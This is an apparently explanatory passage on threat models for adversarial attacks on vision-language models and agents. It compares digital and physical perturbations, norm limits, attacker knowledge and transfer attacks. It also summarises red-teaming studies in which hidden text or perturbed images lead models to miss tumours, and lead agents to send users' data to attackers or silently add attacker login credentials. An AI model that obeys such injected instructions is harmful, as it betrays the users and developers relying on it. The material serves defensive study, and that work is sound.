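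Even if every physical change were faint, digital tests would still miss some physical attacks, because the tests start from particular images and a physical attacker can act at dusk or where the camera sees a sign from the side. Moving the phone enough to shift the image by one pixel can change the values along the edge of every printed letter by far more than 8, so a second photograph of an untouched receipt can fall outside the tested set around the first. The objective of Athalye and colleagues avoids this problem by comparing t(x′) with t(x), the altered and unaltered versions of the same shot.

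The argument does work in a narrow case. If the company has proved that the model is safe within ε = 8 of the photograph as it would have been without the projector, the proof also covers the projector, provided it changes no pixel value by more than 8. A failed search for attacks does not give this guarantee.

Developers can also train a model on the physical effects themselves, as Lu and colleagues did with simulated sensor attacks. Under medium ultrasound blur, the success rate of the weakest model, OpenVLA, rose from almost zero to between 8% and 67%, depending on the task set. Under medium projected light, its success rate barely changed on two of the four task sets. These results come from the simulator, which had underestimated the effect of projected light.

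### Does safety from physical attacks imply safety from digital ones?

A model that has withstood every printed patch might still misread a digitally altered image, because a physical attacker can use only changes that survive the camera, while a digital attacker can also use the many that do not. For example, a pattern that alternates by three units from one pixel to the next would be lost in a photograph but remain intact in an uploaded file.

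The experiments fit this account. Liu and colleagues tested several attacks on LLaVA-1.5 under random transformations like those a camera causes. The success rate of one attack, which spreads faint noise over the whole image, fell from 56.7% to 34.3%, while that of their own patch, optimised for such changes, fell only from 87.5% to 82.5%. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* similarly describes patches, optimised for one exact position, that work in the image file but are so brittle that they would probably fail as stickers. A test with a printer and a camera would miss the model's weakness to both the noise and these position-specific patches.

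A physical attack that succeeds on a single captured image does imply a digital weakness, because anyone who can submit that image as a file can reproduce the failure. The image is an adversarial example in the broad sense, though usually not one within a small ε.

### From uploaded file to injected signal

Many real cases fall between an edited image file and a defaced road sign. They can be ranked by how much control the attacker keeps over the pixel values that reach the model.

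| Case | What the attacker sets | What alters it on the way | Type of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploaded file | Every pixel value | Resizing and compression | Digital |
| Image file fetched from a web page | Every pixel value of that file | The same, and any processing by the website | Digital |
| Image displayed on screen, then captured in an agent's screenshot | Pixel values in one region | Scaling by the browser, marks added by the agent's software, resizing | Digital, over part of the image |
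| Photographed print | Ink on paper | Printer, lighting, lens and sensor | Physical |
| Projected light | Shape, colour and place of the light | Surfaces, other light, lens and sensor | Physical |
| Signal injected into a sensor | Strength and timing of interference | The camera's own electronics | Physical |

#### Screenshots

Some agents operate a computer by taking screenshots and issuing mouse clicks and keystrokes. A screenshot looks like a photograph of the screen, but the computer copies the pixel values directly, with no lens or lamp involved. If the browser shows an image at its original size, the attacker's numbers should arrive in the screenshot unchanged. The attack is digital, although the attacker never sends the agent anything. (An agent that looked at the same monitor through a webcam would face a physical attack.)

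Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *MIP against Agent*, using what they call malicious image patches. The attacker posts a perturbed picture on social media or offers it as a desktop wallpaper. When a user's agent captures the picture during an ordinary task, the model writes the attacker's commands and the agent's software executes them, for example by sending the user's private data to the attacker.

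Their formal version adds several conditions to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. The perturbation must be zero outside a region R, the part of the screen the attacker controls, and must consist of whole numbers so that the screenshot stays a valid image. Before the model receives the screenshot, a separate program called a screen parser finds buttons and text, draws numbered boxes around them and describes them in words. R must not overlap any box, and the perturbation must not change the parser's output. The screenshot is then resized, and the perturbation must still work afterward. It must also make the model produce a complete set of commands in a format the agent's software can run, which is much harder than causing a wrong caption.

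The threat model restricts how the attacker can change the image, but it makes the strong assumption that the attacker has the model's weights, which are used in the search for patches. Aichberger and colleagues report that the patches also worked on user requests and screen layouts they had not been optimised for, and could hijack several agents. The attacker therefore does not need to know what the user will ask or what else will be on the screen.

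#### Photographed prints

Suppose the employee perturbs a scan of the receipt, prints it and photographs the print. If the company's app accepts only live photographs, the attack is physical, because the employee controls what is printed but not the pixel values the app receives. It is a mild physical case, though, because the employee also controls the phone and the lighting and can retake the picture until it looks right. If the app also accepts saved images, the employee has no reason to print the scan.

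#### Signals injected into a sensor

Electromagnetic interference corrupts image data on the connection that carries it away from the sensor, so it bypasses most of the camera, including the lens and the light-sensitive chip. But it meets only half of the digital assumption, because the attacker cannot choose the pixel values. In the attacks Lu and colleagues simulate, the attacker controls only how many coloured stripes appear and where, or how much of the frame is cut off. That control is far too coarse for a perturbation computed pixel by pixel, so the attack counts as physical even though it takes place inside the device.

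#### How often attackers control every pixel

NVIDIA claims that attackers in practice rarely have pixel-level access to an entire image. This is surely right for cars, robots and security cameras, and usually right for agents that work from screenshots. For these agents, NVIDIA gives the example of an attacker who controls only a banner advertisement. *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (2026) describes an exception for phone agents, where a malicious app can overwrite the screenshot file before the agent reads it.

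How much control an attacker has over pixel values depends on the deployment. In a demonstration, NVIDIA had full access to an open model, PaliGemma 2, and could change every pixel of a photograph of a red traffic light. It used optimisation to change the model's answer from "stop" to "go" within eight steps. A person standing at a real junction does not have that control over the image in a passing car.

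The claim does not hold for services whose users supply the images. Someone who uploads a picture to a chatbot, a scan to an insurer or a receipt to an expense system can set every pixel value in the file. So can someone who hosts an image that a model downloads directly, or who adds one to a database that the model searches. A company could limit an employee's control over the pixel values of a receipt by accepting only live photographs taken in its own app, but many receipts now arrive by email as files. As long as the system accepts both, the company has to plan for a digital attacker, because the employee chooses which to submit.

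## What counts as a perturbation, and what the size limit stands for

An employee who uploads a file can set every pixel value in it, but the formal threat model allows each value to change by at most ε. Whoever writes the threat model chooses this limit, and no software enforces it. The limit usually stands for something harder to measure, such as whether anyone would notice the change. How well it does so depends on how one measures the size of the change and on who, if anyone, will look at the image.

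### Measuring the size of a change

Researchers mostly use one of three norms to measure the size of δ, written here as a list of n numbers:

‖δ‖₀ = the number of entries that are not zero

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

‖δ‖∞ = the largest entry, ignoring sign, as in the formal statement

A limit on the L0 norm lets the attacker change a few values by any amount, for example from white to black. A limit on the L∞ norm lets them change every value, but only slightly. A limit on the L2 norm restricts the overall size of the change, which the attacker can spread thinly over the whole image or concentrate in one spot. Jain and colleagues set a separate limit for each type of input to a multimodal model, which makes sense because a changed pixel and a changed word have no common unit.

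A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for vision encoders, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. On the scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 8/255 is about 0.0314. The L2 norm is largest when every value moves by the full amount:

largest ‖δ‖₂ = ε√n = 0.0314 × 388 ≈ 12.2

At 16/255 it is about 24.3. Engineers who grade compressed pictures often use a related measure, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. On the same scale,

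PSNR = 10 log₁₀(n / ‖δ‖₂²)

A higher PSNR means the two images are closer. PSNR can't fall below about 30 dB at ε = 8/255, or about 24 dB at 16/255. Most perturbations stay above these minimums. Random whole-number noise between −8 and 8, for instance, gives about 34 dB.

Unlike PSNR, the L2 norm is not averaged over the image, so the same change to every value produces a larger norm in a larger image. On the A4 page described earlier, which has 4.9 million values, ε = 8/255 allows an L2 norm of about 69, while the PSNR floor is still 30 dB. An L2 budget is therefore hard to interpret unless the study also states the image size.

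The following table applies the measures to four changes to a blank white image of 224 × 224 pixels.

| Change | L0 | L2 | L∞ | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value lowered by 8 | 150,528 | 12.2 | 8/255 | 30 dB |
| Every value lowered by 16 | 150,528 | 24.3 | 16/255 | 24 dB |
| One square of 7 × 7 pixels turned black | 147 | 12.1 | 255/255 | 30 dB |
| Lettering 8 levels darker than the page, covering 5% of it | 7,526 | 2.7 | 8/255 | 43 dB |

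### Why equal norms can look different

Lowering every value by 8 makes the page very slightly off-white, and few people would notice. The black square is obvious at a glance, but the two changes have almost the same L2 norm and PSNR.

Choosing a different norm does not solve the problem, because all three ignore where the changes are. Shuffling the entries of δ among the pixels leaves every norm the same, but it can turn a scatter of faint dots into a faint word or a hard edge. Human vision depends heavily on such arrangements. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison by Wang and Bovik in which images at the same L2 distance from a reference look very different from one another. They add that whether people notice a change also depends on how long they look and whether they have a reason to search for it. A change can also be large in all three norms but hard to see, as with the one-pixel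 shift mentioned earlier.

A perturbation within a norm limit can also change the right answer. On a small image of a receipt, about five black pixels could close the top of a printed 4 and turn €41.80 into €91.80. That changes 15 values and has an L2 norm of 3.9, well within a limit of 12.2, yet a model that reports €91.80 is correct. An L∞ limit of 8/255 prevents this on a clearly printed receipt, because black ink stays nearly black and white paper nearly white. For documents, this is a better argument for L∞ than any claim about what people can see.

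### Five things an attacker might be free to submit

Gilmer and colleagues propose describing the attacker's options by what the image must look like or contain, without using norms. They also ask whether the attacker chooses the starting image or must work with a given one. Their taxonomy has five action spaces, which are sets of inputs the attacker may submit.

| Action space | Starting image | Condition on what the attacker submits | Example in the expense system |
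|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Given | No person can tell it from the original | The €41.80 receipt, with changes that a clerk could not find with both files open side by side |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Given | The content is still the same | The same receipt with a coffee stain and a garish background, still plainly for €41.80 |
| Non-suspicious input | None needed | A person would take it for a real input | Any image that the auditor would accept as an ordinary receipt |
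| Content-constrained input | None needed | It carries some required content | Any image with a valid merchant tax number, if a separate program checks for one |
| Unconstrained input | None needed | None | Any image at all, including coloured static, if nobody ever looks |

The employee fits the non-suspicious row best. Employees collect many receipts and can choose which one to alter. The auditor sees only the submitted file, not an original, so a stain or an odd background is acceptable as long as it looks accidental. Most approved claims never reach the auditor, and the images in those could be pure static, but the employee can't predict which claims the auditor will sample and so has to make them all look ordinary.

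### The objection that few real attackers work this way

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues found well over fifty papers on defences that used essentially the same rules, under which the attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may change it by at most ε in some norm. Of the five categories in the taxonomy, the closest match is the indistinguishable perturbation, the only one for which they could not find a convincing real system. Real attackers seemed to have more freedom than these rules allow. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to evade software that recognises the broadcast, but can crop the picture because the viewers want the stream and will tolerate it. Spammers design image advertisements from scratch. A person who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on every model.

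Gilmer and colleagues' discussion of cheque fraud applies almost directly to the expense system. Other researchers had suggested that a criminal might perturb a cheque so that a bank's software read a larger amount. Gilmer and colleagues reply that the bank would reverse the payment sooner if a teller saw that the image did not match the amount paid, so ordinary forgery might work better for the criminal.

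Gilmer and colleagues also tested whether a defence that is robust within a norm limit withstands changes outside it. They took the strongest known defence for MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. It was built to withstand L∞ changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and nobody had broken it within that limit. They left the digit and its immediate surroundings alone and changed the background freely. A person could still read every digit, but the model's accuracy fell to 0%. In a simpler attack, which required no information about the model, they drew a line across the image at a random angle. Half the time, they caused an error within six tries.

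In the crudest attack in the paper, called the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered inputs and waits for the model to make a mistake. For example, an employee could file honest receipts and keep quiet whenever the model reads an amount too high. Many of the defences reviewed in the paper made the model less accurate on unaltered images, which makes this attack succeed more often. The formal statement excludes such cases, which is reasonable for measuring the effect of δ, but the company loses the same money whether or not the image was altered.

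### What the limit is good for

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagrees with part of this argument in the same paper. He argues that the number of images on which a model fails rarely matters for security, because attackers care more about whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models. Small gradient-based perturbations produce errors with these properties, even though the perturbed images make up a tiny share of all possible images. He also defends research on small-norm perturbations as basic science that may help security later.

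The limit also has a practical advantage. If a change is too small to alter the right answer, researchers can test millions of altered images without having anyone relabel them. Goodfellow and two co-authors introduced the norm-limited problem for this reason, as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped its solutions would carry over to harder problems. Gilmer and colleagues report that the solutions had not yet done so. Evaluation also proved harder than expected. A norm limit defines an exact worst case, but computing it is NP-hard in general, so no known method stays practical as models grow.

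A defined worst case still lets an engineer compare two models on equal terms and decide what a gain in robustness is worth. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which a model trained to resist perturbations made more errors on ordinary images than an undefended one. The trained model was the better choice only if attackers using that kind of perturbation were present at least 7.1% of the time. An expense department can compare that threshold with the share of its claims it expects to be such attacks, and it might well doubt that the share is as high as one in fourteen.

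#### When someone else passes the image on

Work published since 2018 offers better examples of attackers who need stealth. In *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations*, the attacker posts a manipulated image on the web or social media, and an innocent user downloads it and gives it to a model. The model behaves normally until the user raises a particular subject, and then gives the attacker's message. The attack depends on the user, who would probably not pass on an image that looked wrong. The malicious social media pictures of Aichberger and colleagues rely on ordinary users in a similar way, as does the hotel that sends perturbed receipts to its guests.

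These cases only partly answer the objection. The person who downloads the picture has never seen the original, so the picture only has to look normal. In the taxonomy's terms, the attacker needs a non-suspicious input, and a small ε is one of many ways to get one.

A perturbed image must stay closer to the original when the person changing it wants to keep the picture. *Leave My Images Alone* (Shao, Liu and colleagues) describes a tool for people who share photographs online and do not want models to extract their identity or location. The tool adds a nearly imperceptible perturbation to stop a model from analysing the image. The "attacker" here is the photograph's owner, who has the original and would presumably reject a version with visible damage. This is close to the case that Gilmer and colleagues could not find, in which the perturbed image must be indistinguishable from the original,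 although an owner who cared enough about privacy might accept some visible noise.

#### When the user is the attacker

The employee uploads the receipt, so the auditor is the only person left to deceive. An invisible perturbation does this badly because the printed total is still €41.80, while the company's records show a payment of €91.80. An auditor who compares the two will see the discrepancy at once, even if the perturbation itself can't be seen. A competent forgery that shows €91.80 would match the records.

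The perturbation does let the employee blame the software for misreading a genuine receipt. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge deniability as a benefit of subtle attacks. The excuse would be plausible once, but much less so after several misreadings that all favoured the same person.

Stealth matters more to a submitter when a person also reads the file and checks its content, not just the payment. Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* gives two recent examples from text documents. In July 2026, a plaintiff in Connecticut filed a motion with instructions to AI models scattered through it in three-point white type, and was later sanctioned. A study of 196,682 résumés in May 2026 found hidden instructions in roughly 1% of them. These examples show that people do try to influence a model without a human reader noticing, but they did it by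 typing words, which supports the suspicion of Gilmer and colleagues that attackers prefer methods that need no machine learning.

### Text in an image

The employee could also type words onto the receipt image. Like the printed signs of Ling and colleagues, black words on a white page change pixels by more than any small ε allows. Both work because the model reads the words, so changing the font or moving them to another corner of the page doesn't change their meaning.

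Text in an image can mislead a model even if it contains no instruction. *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models* reports earlier findings that printing a word into an image pulls the model's output towards that word's meaning. The label "taxi" on a restaurant bill might have this effect. If the text gives an instruction, such as to approve the claim, the attack is a prompt injection.

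#### Faint and inconspicuous text

Classifying a change by size usually gives the same result as classifying it by mechanism, but faint text is an exception. The lettering in the last row of the earlier table is only 8 levels darker than the page, so it meets an L∞ limit of 8/255. Measured by L2 or PSNR, it is a much smaller change than that limit allows. It is therefore a perturbation in the narrow sense, even though it would mislead the model by being read as text. A proof that no perturbation within 8/255 changes the reported total would also cover this lettering, but a gradient search might never produce a sentence.

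Some attacks combine the two mechanisms. *Invisible Visual Prompt Injection*, an entry in the security vendor Promptfoo's database, describes one that adds a text overlay and noise to an image and keeps the overlay within a norm limit.

*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models follow faint or tiny text. It used 18 medical images, each showing a confirmed cancer, and inserted an instruction to describe the organ but state that it looked healthy. The instruction was in large high-contrast letters, low-contrast letters or tiny letters. GPT-4o and Reka Core missed about as many tumours with the faint and tiny versions as with the obvious one. Low contrast partly protected the two Claude models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 58% of tumours with the obvious text, 33% with the faint text and 17% with no injected instruction.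 Claude 3 Opus missed 69% with the obvious text and 14% with the faint text, which is below the 35% it missed with no injected instruction, so the faint text apparently had no effect on it.

In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) compared conspicuous text with text disguised as part of the display. They took ten surgical video clips with visible bleeding and added text falsely stating that there was none. The table gives the share of correct answers.

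| Model | No added text | Conspicuous overlay | Styled as device information | Small red text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 77% | 93% | 87% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 57% | 90% | 83% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 100% | 42% | 58% | 88% |
| GPT-o4-mini-high | 80% | 50% | 50% | 73% |

The conspicuous overlay did more damage than either disguise in every comparison except one, which was a tie. An attacker who disguises the text may therefore make it less effective. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the disguised text still caused clinically relevant declines in all four models, though for Gemini 2.5 Pro the fall was from 100% to 93%, or fewer than one clip in ten. The models in both studies are also well behind current ones. The disguised text is a good example of a non-suspicious input because a surgeon could see it without suspecting anything, and no norm limit describes it well.

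#### The InkJect report

In July 2026, the security company DeepKeep (2026) announced what it called a new class of vulnerability, InkJect. The attacker places an image with hidden instructions in a public code repository, and a developer asks a model to build something using that repository. In one test, the developer wanted a simple information page for a website. The model also added a login system with administrator credentials that the attacker could use, and did not mention it. DeepKeep names GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 as susceptible.

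The basic finding is plausible, since Malwarebytes describes a separate demonstration by the academic ASSET Research Group in which instructions inside a repository image steered an AI coding agent during a later task. The claim of novelty is wrong, because Clusmann and colleagues had published tests of low-contrast and tiny text more than a year earlier. Vivian (2026), in the Taiwanese tutorial series *AI 黑魔法（10）*, traces the idea to October 2023, when Riley Goodside put white writing on a white image and a model obeyed it. DeepKeep also says that the attack has received minimal academic attention, with little more than one paper devoted to it. But all but 7 of the 65 studies that Jain and colleagues tabulate involve images or video, so at least half of the 14 studies on controlling a model's behaviour must involve them.

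The strength of the attack is unknown. DeepKeep, which sells protection against such attacks, says that success rates varied across the four models but does not report the rates or the number of trials. *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (Davison, 2026) repeats DeepKeep's announcement almost word for word, so it is not independent confirmation.

InkJect's techniques also fall on both sides of the size limit. One is white text on a white background. In an image, letters of exactly the same white as the page would leave no trace in the pixels, so they must differ from it at least slightly, and they may well fit within 8/255. (In a PDF or web page, software can extract the words from the file whatever their colour.) Another technique skews the lettering so that text-scanning software fails to read it but the model still can. Skewed text can be plainly visible and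 far outside any small ε. A company checking whether its tests covered InkJect would have to consider each technique separately.

### Patches and whole-image changes

Unlike faint noise, a localised patch changes a few pixels without limit and leaves the rest alone. Researchers describe it with a mask M, an array that is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. The submitted image is then x + M ⊙ δ, where ⊙ multiplies the two arrays entry by entry. The mask restricts the attacker more than an L0 limit, which lets them scatter the changed values anywhere. The formula only approximates printed patches, because a camera alters them.

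Hoscilowicz and Janicki (2025), in *Adversarial Confusion Attack*, tested patches and whole-image changes with the same method. Their goal was to make a model produce nonsense or confident descriptions of things that are not there. They searched for changes that maximise the entropy of the model's next token,

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where p(v) is the probability the model gives to token v, and the sum runs over the 50 likeliest tokens. Entropy is low when the model strongly favours one continuation and high when it spreads its probability over many. To score a result, they divided the entropy for the altered image by the entropy for the clean image or for one with random noise, whichever was higher. A ratio of 1 means that the attack did no better than these baselines.

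The whole-image tests used a web page screenshot of 448 × 448 pixels. The patch covered 224 × 224 pixels in the middle of a larger screenshot, about 9% of the image. The table gives the best average ratio from three search settings. The last column concerns transfer, meaning success against a model the attacker did not use in the search.

| Change | Models used in the search | A model left out of the search |
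|---|---|---|
| Whole image, no limit (ε = 1) | 5.08 | 1.65 |
| Whole image, ε = 0.01 | 2.30 | 1.13 |
| Patch, no limit inside it | 3.05 | Not tested |

The patch had more than half the effect of the unlimited whole-image change while altering less than a tenth of the pixels. The results behind the average were uneven, and the ratio for LLaVA-1.6 was only 1.17. The comparison is also rough because the screenshots differed in size.

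Only the unlimited whole-image change transferred to any notable degree. Hoscilowicz and Janicki also showed such images to commercial models and asked for a description. GPT-5.1, GPT-4o and two others described scenes that were not there, such as a football match, while Gemini 3.0 correctly reported static or noise and Grok 4 refused to answer. With ε = 0.01, the commercial models described the original website accurately. That budget is about 2.5 levels out of 255, less than a third of the usual 8. Hoscilowicz and Janicki tested nothing between it and no limit, so their result does not show whether a perturbation at 8/255 would have transferred. Success on known models also predicted transfer poorly. Without a limit, the search setting with the highest ratio on the models used in the search (5.08) had the lowest ratio on the omitted model (1.14).

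Hoscilowicz and Janicki suggest that website owners could use the attack to keep AI agents away. They argue that invisibility would be "a preference rather than a requirement", because human visitors can ignore a square of coloured noise. Such a website owner is a realistic attacker who does not need a small ε. But the owner does not know which model will visit, so the patch would have to transfer to models that were not used to find it. Hoscilowicz and Janicki tested patches only on models that were.

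### Noise with no original image

With ε = 1, the attacker can turn the screenshot into any other image, and Gemini's answer suggests that little of the website was still visible. The correct description of the result is "noise", even though the search began from a screenshot. A model that reports a football match is therefore wrong, which makes the image an adversarial example in the broad sense.

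One could make such an image fit the narrow definition by choosing a starting image for it. Every image is within 128/255 of a plain mid-grey image, so a budget that large excludes nothing. The condition that the model must be right about the starting image x then tests only whether it recognises a grey rectangle.

A threat model can define success even when there is no original image, as when the employee submits static and the model reports a restaurant bill for €91.80. It has to specify the right answer for the submitted image, which here is that the image is not a receipt and the claim should go to a clerk. It also has to specify whether anyone will look at the image before the company pays, because that determines whether the employee can use static.

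## What the attacker knows

The size limit and other rules determine which images the employee may submit. The employee's knowledge of the expense system does not change which images are allowed, but it affects whether they can find one that makes the model report €91.80. Two employees with the same upload rights can therefore pose very different risks.

### NIST's three categories

In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks into three categories by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data, architecture and hyperparameters (settings the developer chooses before training). In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system. They may be able to send inputs to the model, but they don't know how the developer trained it. Grey-box attacks fall in between. For example,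 the attacker might know the architecture but not the weights, or know both but not the training data.

These definitions are a poor fit for perturbation attacks on multimodal products. Someone who downloads an open model can compute the gradient of any answer with respect to any pixel without seeing a training image. That gradient is all a gradient search needs from the model, but by NIST's definitions the attack is grey-box because the attacker lacks the training data. Papers on perturbations usually call it white-box, which is the more useful label here. The definitions also don't cover the attacker's knowledge of the prompt or the starting image, and a perturbation may depend on both.

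### Eight things an attacker may or may not know

A threat model for a multimodal system can separately list the system prompt, which is the operator's standing instruction to the model, and the user's question, which is the text that arrives with the image. In the expense system, the company's fixed prompt serves as both.

| Item | What knowing it allows | What the employee probably knows |
|---|---|---|
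| Vision encoder | Computing which pixel changes alter the image's features | Not the weights, but public encoders may resemble it |
| Projection layer | Predicting how the features will reach the language model | Nothing |
| Language model | Searching for an answer with exact wording | The provider's name, perhaps the model's |
| System prompt | Aiming for an answer that the company's software will accept | The expense rules, but not the wording |
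| User's question | Optimising for the question the model will answer | That it asks for a merchant, date and total |
| Source image | Fitting every pixel change to one picture | Everything |
| Preprocessing | Working on the array that the encoder will receive | The resizing rules, if the provider publishes them |
| Defences | Looking for changes that they miss | Nothing |

If each of the eight items is either known or unknown, there are 2⁸ = 256 combinations. One is fully white-box, one is fully black-box, and the other 254 are grey-box. The employee and the hotel that sends perturbed receipts to its guests are both grey-box attackers with different knowledge. The hotel knows the source image as well as the employee does, but it may not know which company's model will read the receipt or what that model will be asked.

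The items also differ in how useful they are to an attacker. If a company built a system with the dimensions Lee and colleagues describe, using a public encoder and a secret language model, more than 99.9% of its parameters would be secret. The public encoder might still be all an attacker needed to make the model misdescribe a picture.

### Why evaluators assume full knowledge

Few people who attack a commercial model have its weights. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, and say that researchers study them mainly to evaluate defences and to test systems against the worst case, in which the attacker also knows the defences.

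An informed attacker can submit any image that an ignorant one can, so a proof that no perturbation within ε changes the total holds whatever the employee knows. A failed search by someone without the weights, however, reveals little about what someone with them could find. Secrecy can also end after the test, for instance if someone leaks the weights or works out which public encoder the provider used. Testing with the weights is also practical, since a provider testing its own model already has them and following gradients is much more efficient than guessing.

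However, a white-box success rate poorly predicts what real attackers will achieve, and it may not even be a reliable upper limit. If perturbations computed on another model succeed more often than those computed on the target's own weights, the white-box search was too weak.

### How a perturbation transfers

An attacker who lacks the target's weights can compute a perturbation on a surrogate, a model they can inspect, and hope that it transfers. Suppose they want a closed model to describe a photograph of a street as a picture of a cat. They choose a photograph of a cat, x_tar, and a few public vision encoders. Write g_m(x) for the vector that encoder m uses to summarise image x. The attacker then solves

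minimise over δ: Σ_m [1 − cos(g_m(x + δ), g_m(x_tar))], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. The resulting image still looks like a street to a person, but the surrogates produce similar vectors for it and the cat image. The search doesn't use a language model or a prompt, and the attacker doesn't have to write the word "cat".

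For the attack to work, the closed model's encoder must also place the altered street near the cat. This is plausible if encoders that learn to recognise cats come to rely on some of the same visual cues, even when different companies train them. The cues need not be identical. Let J be a measure of how close the closed model's features are to those of the target image, and let d be a small step computed on the surrogates. For a small step size α,

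J(δ + αd) ≈ J(δ) + α⟨∇J, d⟩

The inner product ⟨∇J, d⟩ is positive whenever the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart. Each step only has to help a little on the closed model, because hundreds of them add up. If the closed model relied on unrelated cues, the inner product would be close to zero and the steps would achieve almost nothing.

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) make this condition an explicit assumption in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. Their method also matches parts of the altered image to parts of the target image. They assume that making correctly matched parts more alike on a surrogate helps on the closed model, and that making wrongly matched parts more alike does not. From this and some conditions on step size, they prove that careful matching beats indiscriminate matching over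 a single step. They note that the proof does not establish the assumption for any particular closed model, so the evidence for transfer has to come from experiments.

#### Why attackers use several surrogates

A surrogate's gradient reflects both cues that other encoders share and quirks specific to that surrogate. If the quirks of three surrogates were unrelated and equally large, averaging the gradients would preserve the shared part and shrink the quirks to 1/√3, or about 58%, of their original size. Real encoders don't fully meet these assumptions, but the number of surrogates still matters a great deal in practice.

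In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) compared the success rates of their FRA-Attack using one surrogate model and using three. With three public versions of CLIP as surrogates, the attack succeeded on 44.5% of image pairs against GPT-5.4, 76.8% against Claude Opus 4.6 and 50.8% against Gemini 3 Flash. With only one of these CLIP versions, the rates were 6%, 23% and 14%, respectively. All three versions are free to download, so an attacker can get the higher success rates without learning anything about the target.

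### Jailbreak images mostly failed to transfer

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested how much an attacker loses by not having the target's weights. They computed jailbreak images on some open models and tried them on others, using more than 40 models in all. Each image had to be universal, meaning that the same image should make a model comply with many different harmful requests. The search minimised

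−Σ_n Σ_k log P_k(r_n | q_n, image)

where q_n is a harmful request, r_n is an answer that complies with it, and k runs over the models under attack. Claude 3 Opus then scored the models' answers for how harmful and how useful to the requester they were.

When the researchers had the weights, the attack always worked, usually within 500 gradient steps. A single image could jailbreak eight models at once, including on requests that were not used to optimize it. The same images had little or no effect on models they had not been optimized against. Transfer did not improve when the attacked models shared the target's vision encoder or language model, or when the researchers attacked a larger set of unrelated models.

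Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for targets similar enough for transfer to work. They took four models that started from the same encoder, language model and projector, and differed only in that three had extra training data. An image computed on the fourth raised its harmfulness score to about 87.5%, and raised the scores of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. Further training on the same data also weakened the attack. The image produced a score of about 87.5% on a model that had been through its training data once, but only about 40% after three passes, not far above the 30% or so without an attack.

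Attacking eight close relatives of the target together brought the score near its maximum for every target except one. No image transferred to that model, whose developers had trained the connector separately before training it with the language model. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that they have no mathematical definition of "highly similar". An outsider is unlikely to have eight close relatives of a commercial provider's model, but may be able to find them if a company has fine-tuned a popular open model for its expense system, because other versions of the same model are probably available online.

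The researchers do not claim that transfer attacks on such models are impossible, only that they tried hard and mostly failed.

### Changed descriptions often transferred

Jia and colleagues designed an attack, IAU-FOA, to make a closed model describe one photograph as if it were another. They paired 1,000 photographs with 1,000 randomly chosen target photographs and used five public encoders to compute a perturbation for each pair. To make the perturbations less dependent on those encoders, they varied the brightness and colour balance of the images while computing them. They tested the perturbed photographs on five closed models in August 2026.

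| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2% |
| Average | 66.7% |

The attackers did not have the weights of any of these models, so keeping the weights secret did not prevent the attack. However, Jia and colleagues chose several settings by checking which worked best on six earlier closed models from the same three companies. The average success rate on those six was 75.0%. The lower rate on the newer models may be a fairer measure, because they were not used for tuning. But two older attacks also did worse on the newer models, by 12 and 14 percentage points, so the newer models were probably also harder to attack.

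The success rate also depends on which photographs are used. In some experiments on the six earlier models, Jia and colleagues used only 100 pairs, and the success rate was 85.5%, compared with 75.0% on the larger set. The two older attacks also scored about ten points higher on the 100 pairs, which suggests that those pairs were easier.

Attackers with the same knowledge can have very different success rates. Jia and colleagues gave two other older attacks, COA and AnyAttack, the same surrogates and budget. Against the six earlier models, these attacks succeeded in 0.1% and 0.6% of cases. A provider that had tested only those two would have wrongly concluded that attackers without its weights could do almost nothing.

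The budget in these tests was 16/255, twice the limit in the sample claim about the expense system. Yuan and colleagues tested FRA-Attack at different budgets on 100 pairs. Its success rate, averaged over three closed models, was 4.0% at 4/255, 28.3% at 8/255, 60.0% at 16/255 and 80.0% at 32/255. If IAU-FOA behaves similarly, its rates at 8/255 would be far below those in the table.

### Why both results can hold

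The two attacks depend in different ways on the parts of the model that the attacker cannot see. To change a description, the attacker moves the features of a street image towards those of a real photograph of a cat. Any competent model has learned to describe a cat when it receives such features, so the attacker does not need to know the projector or the language model.

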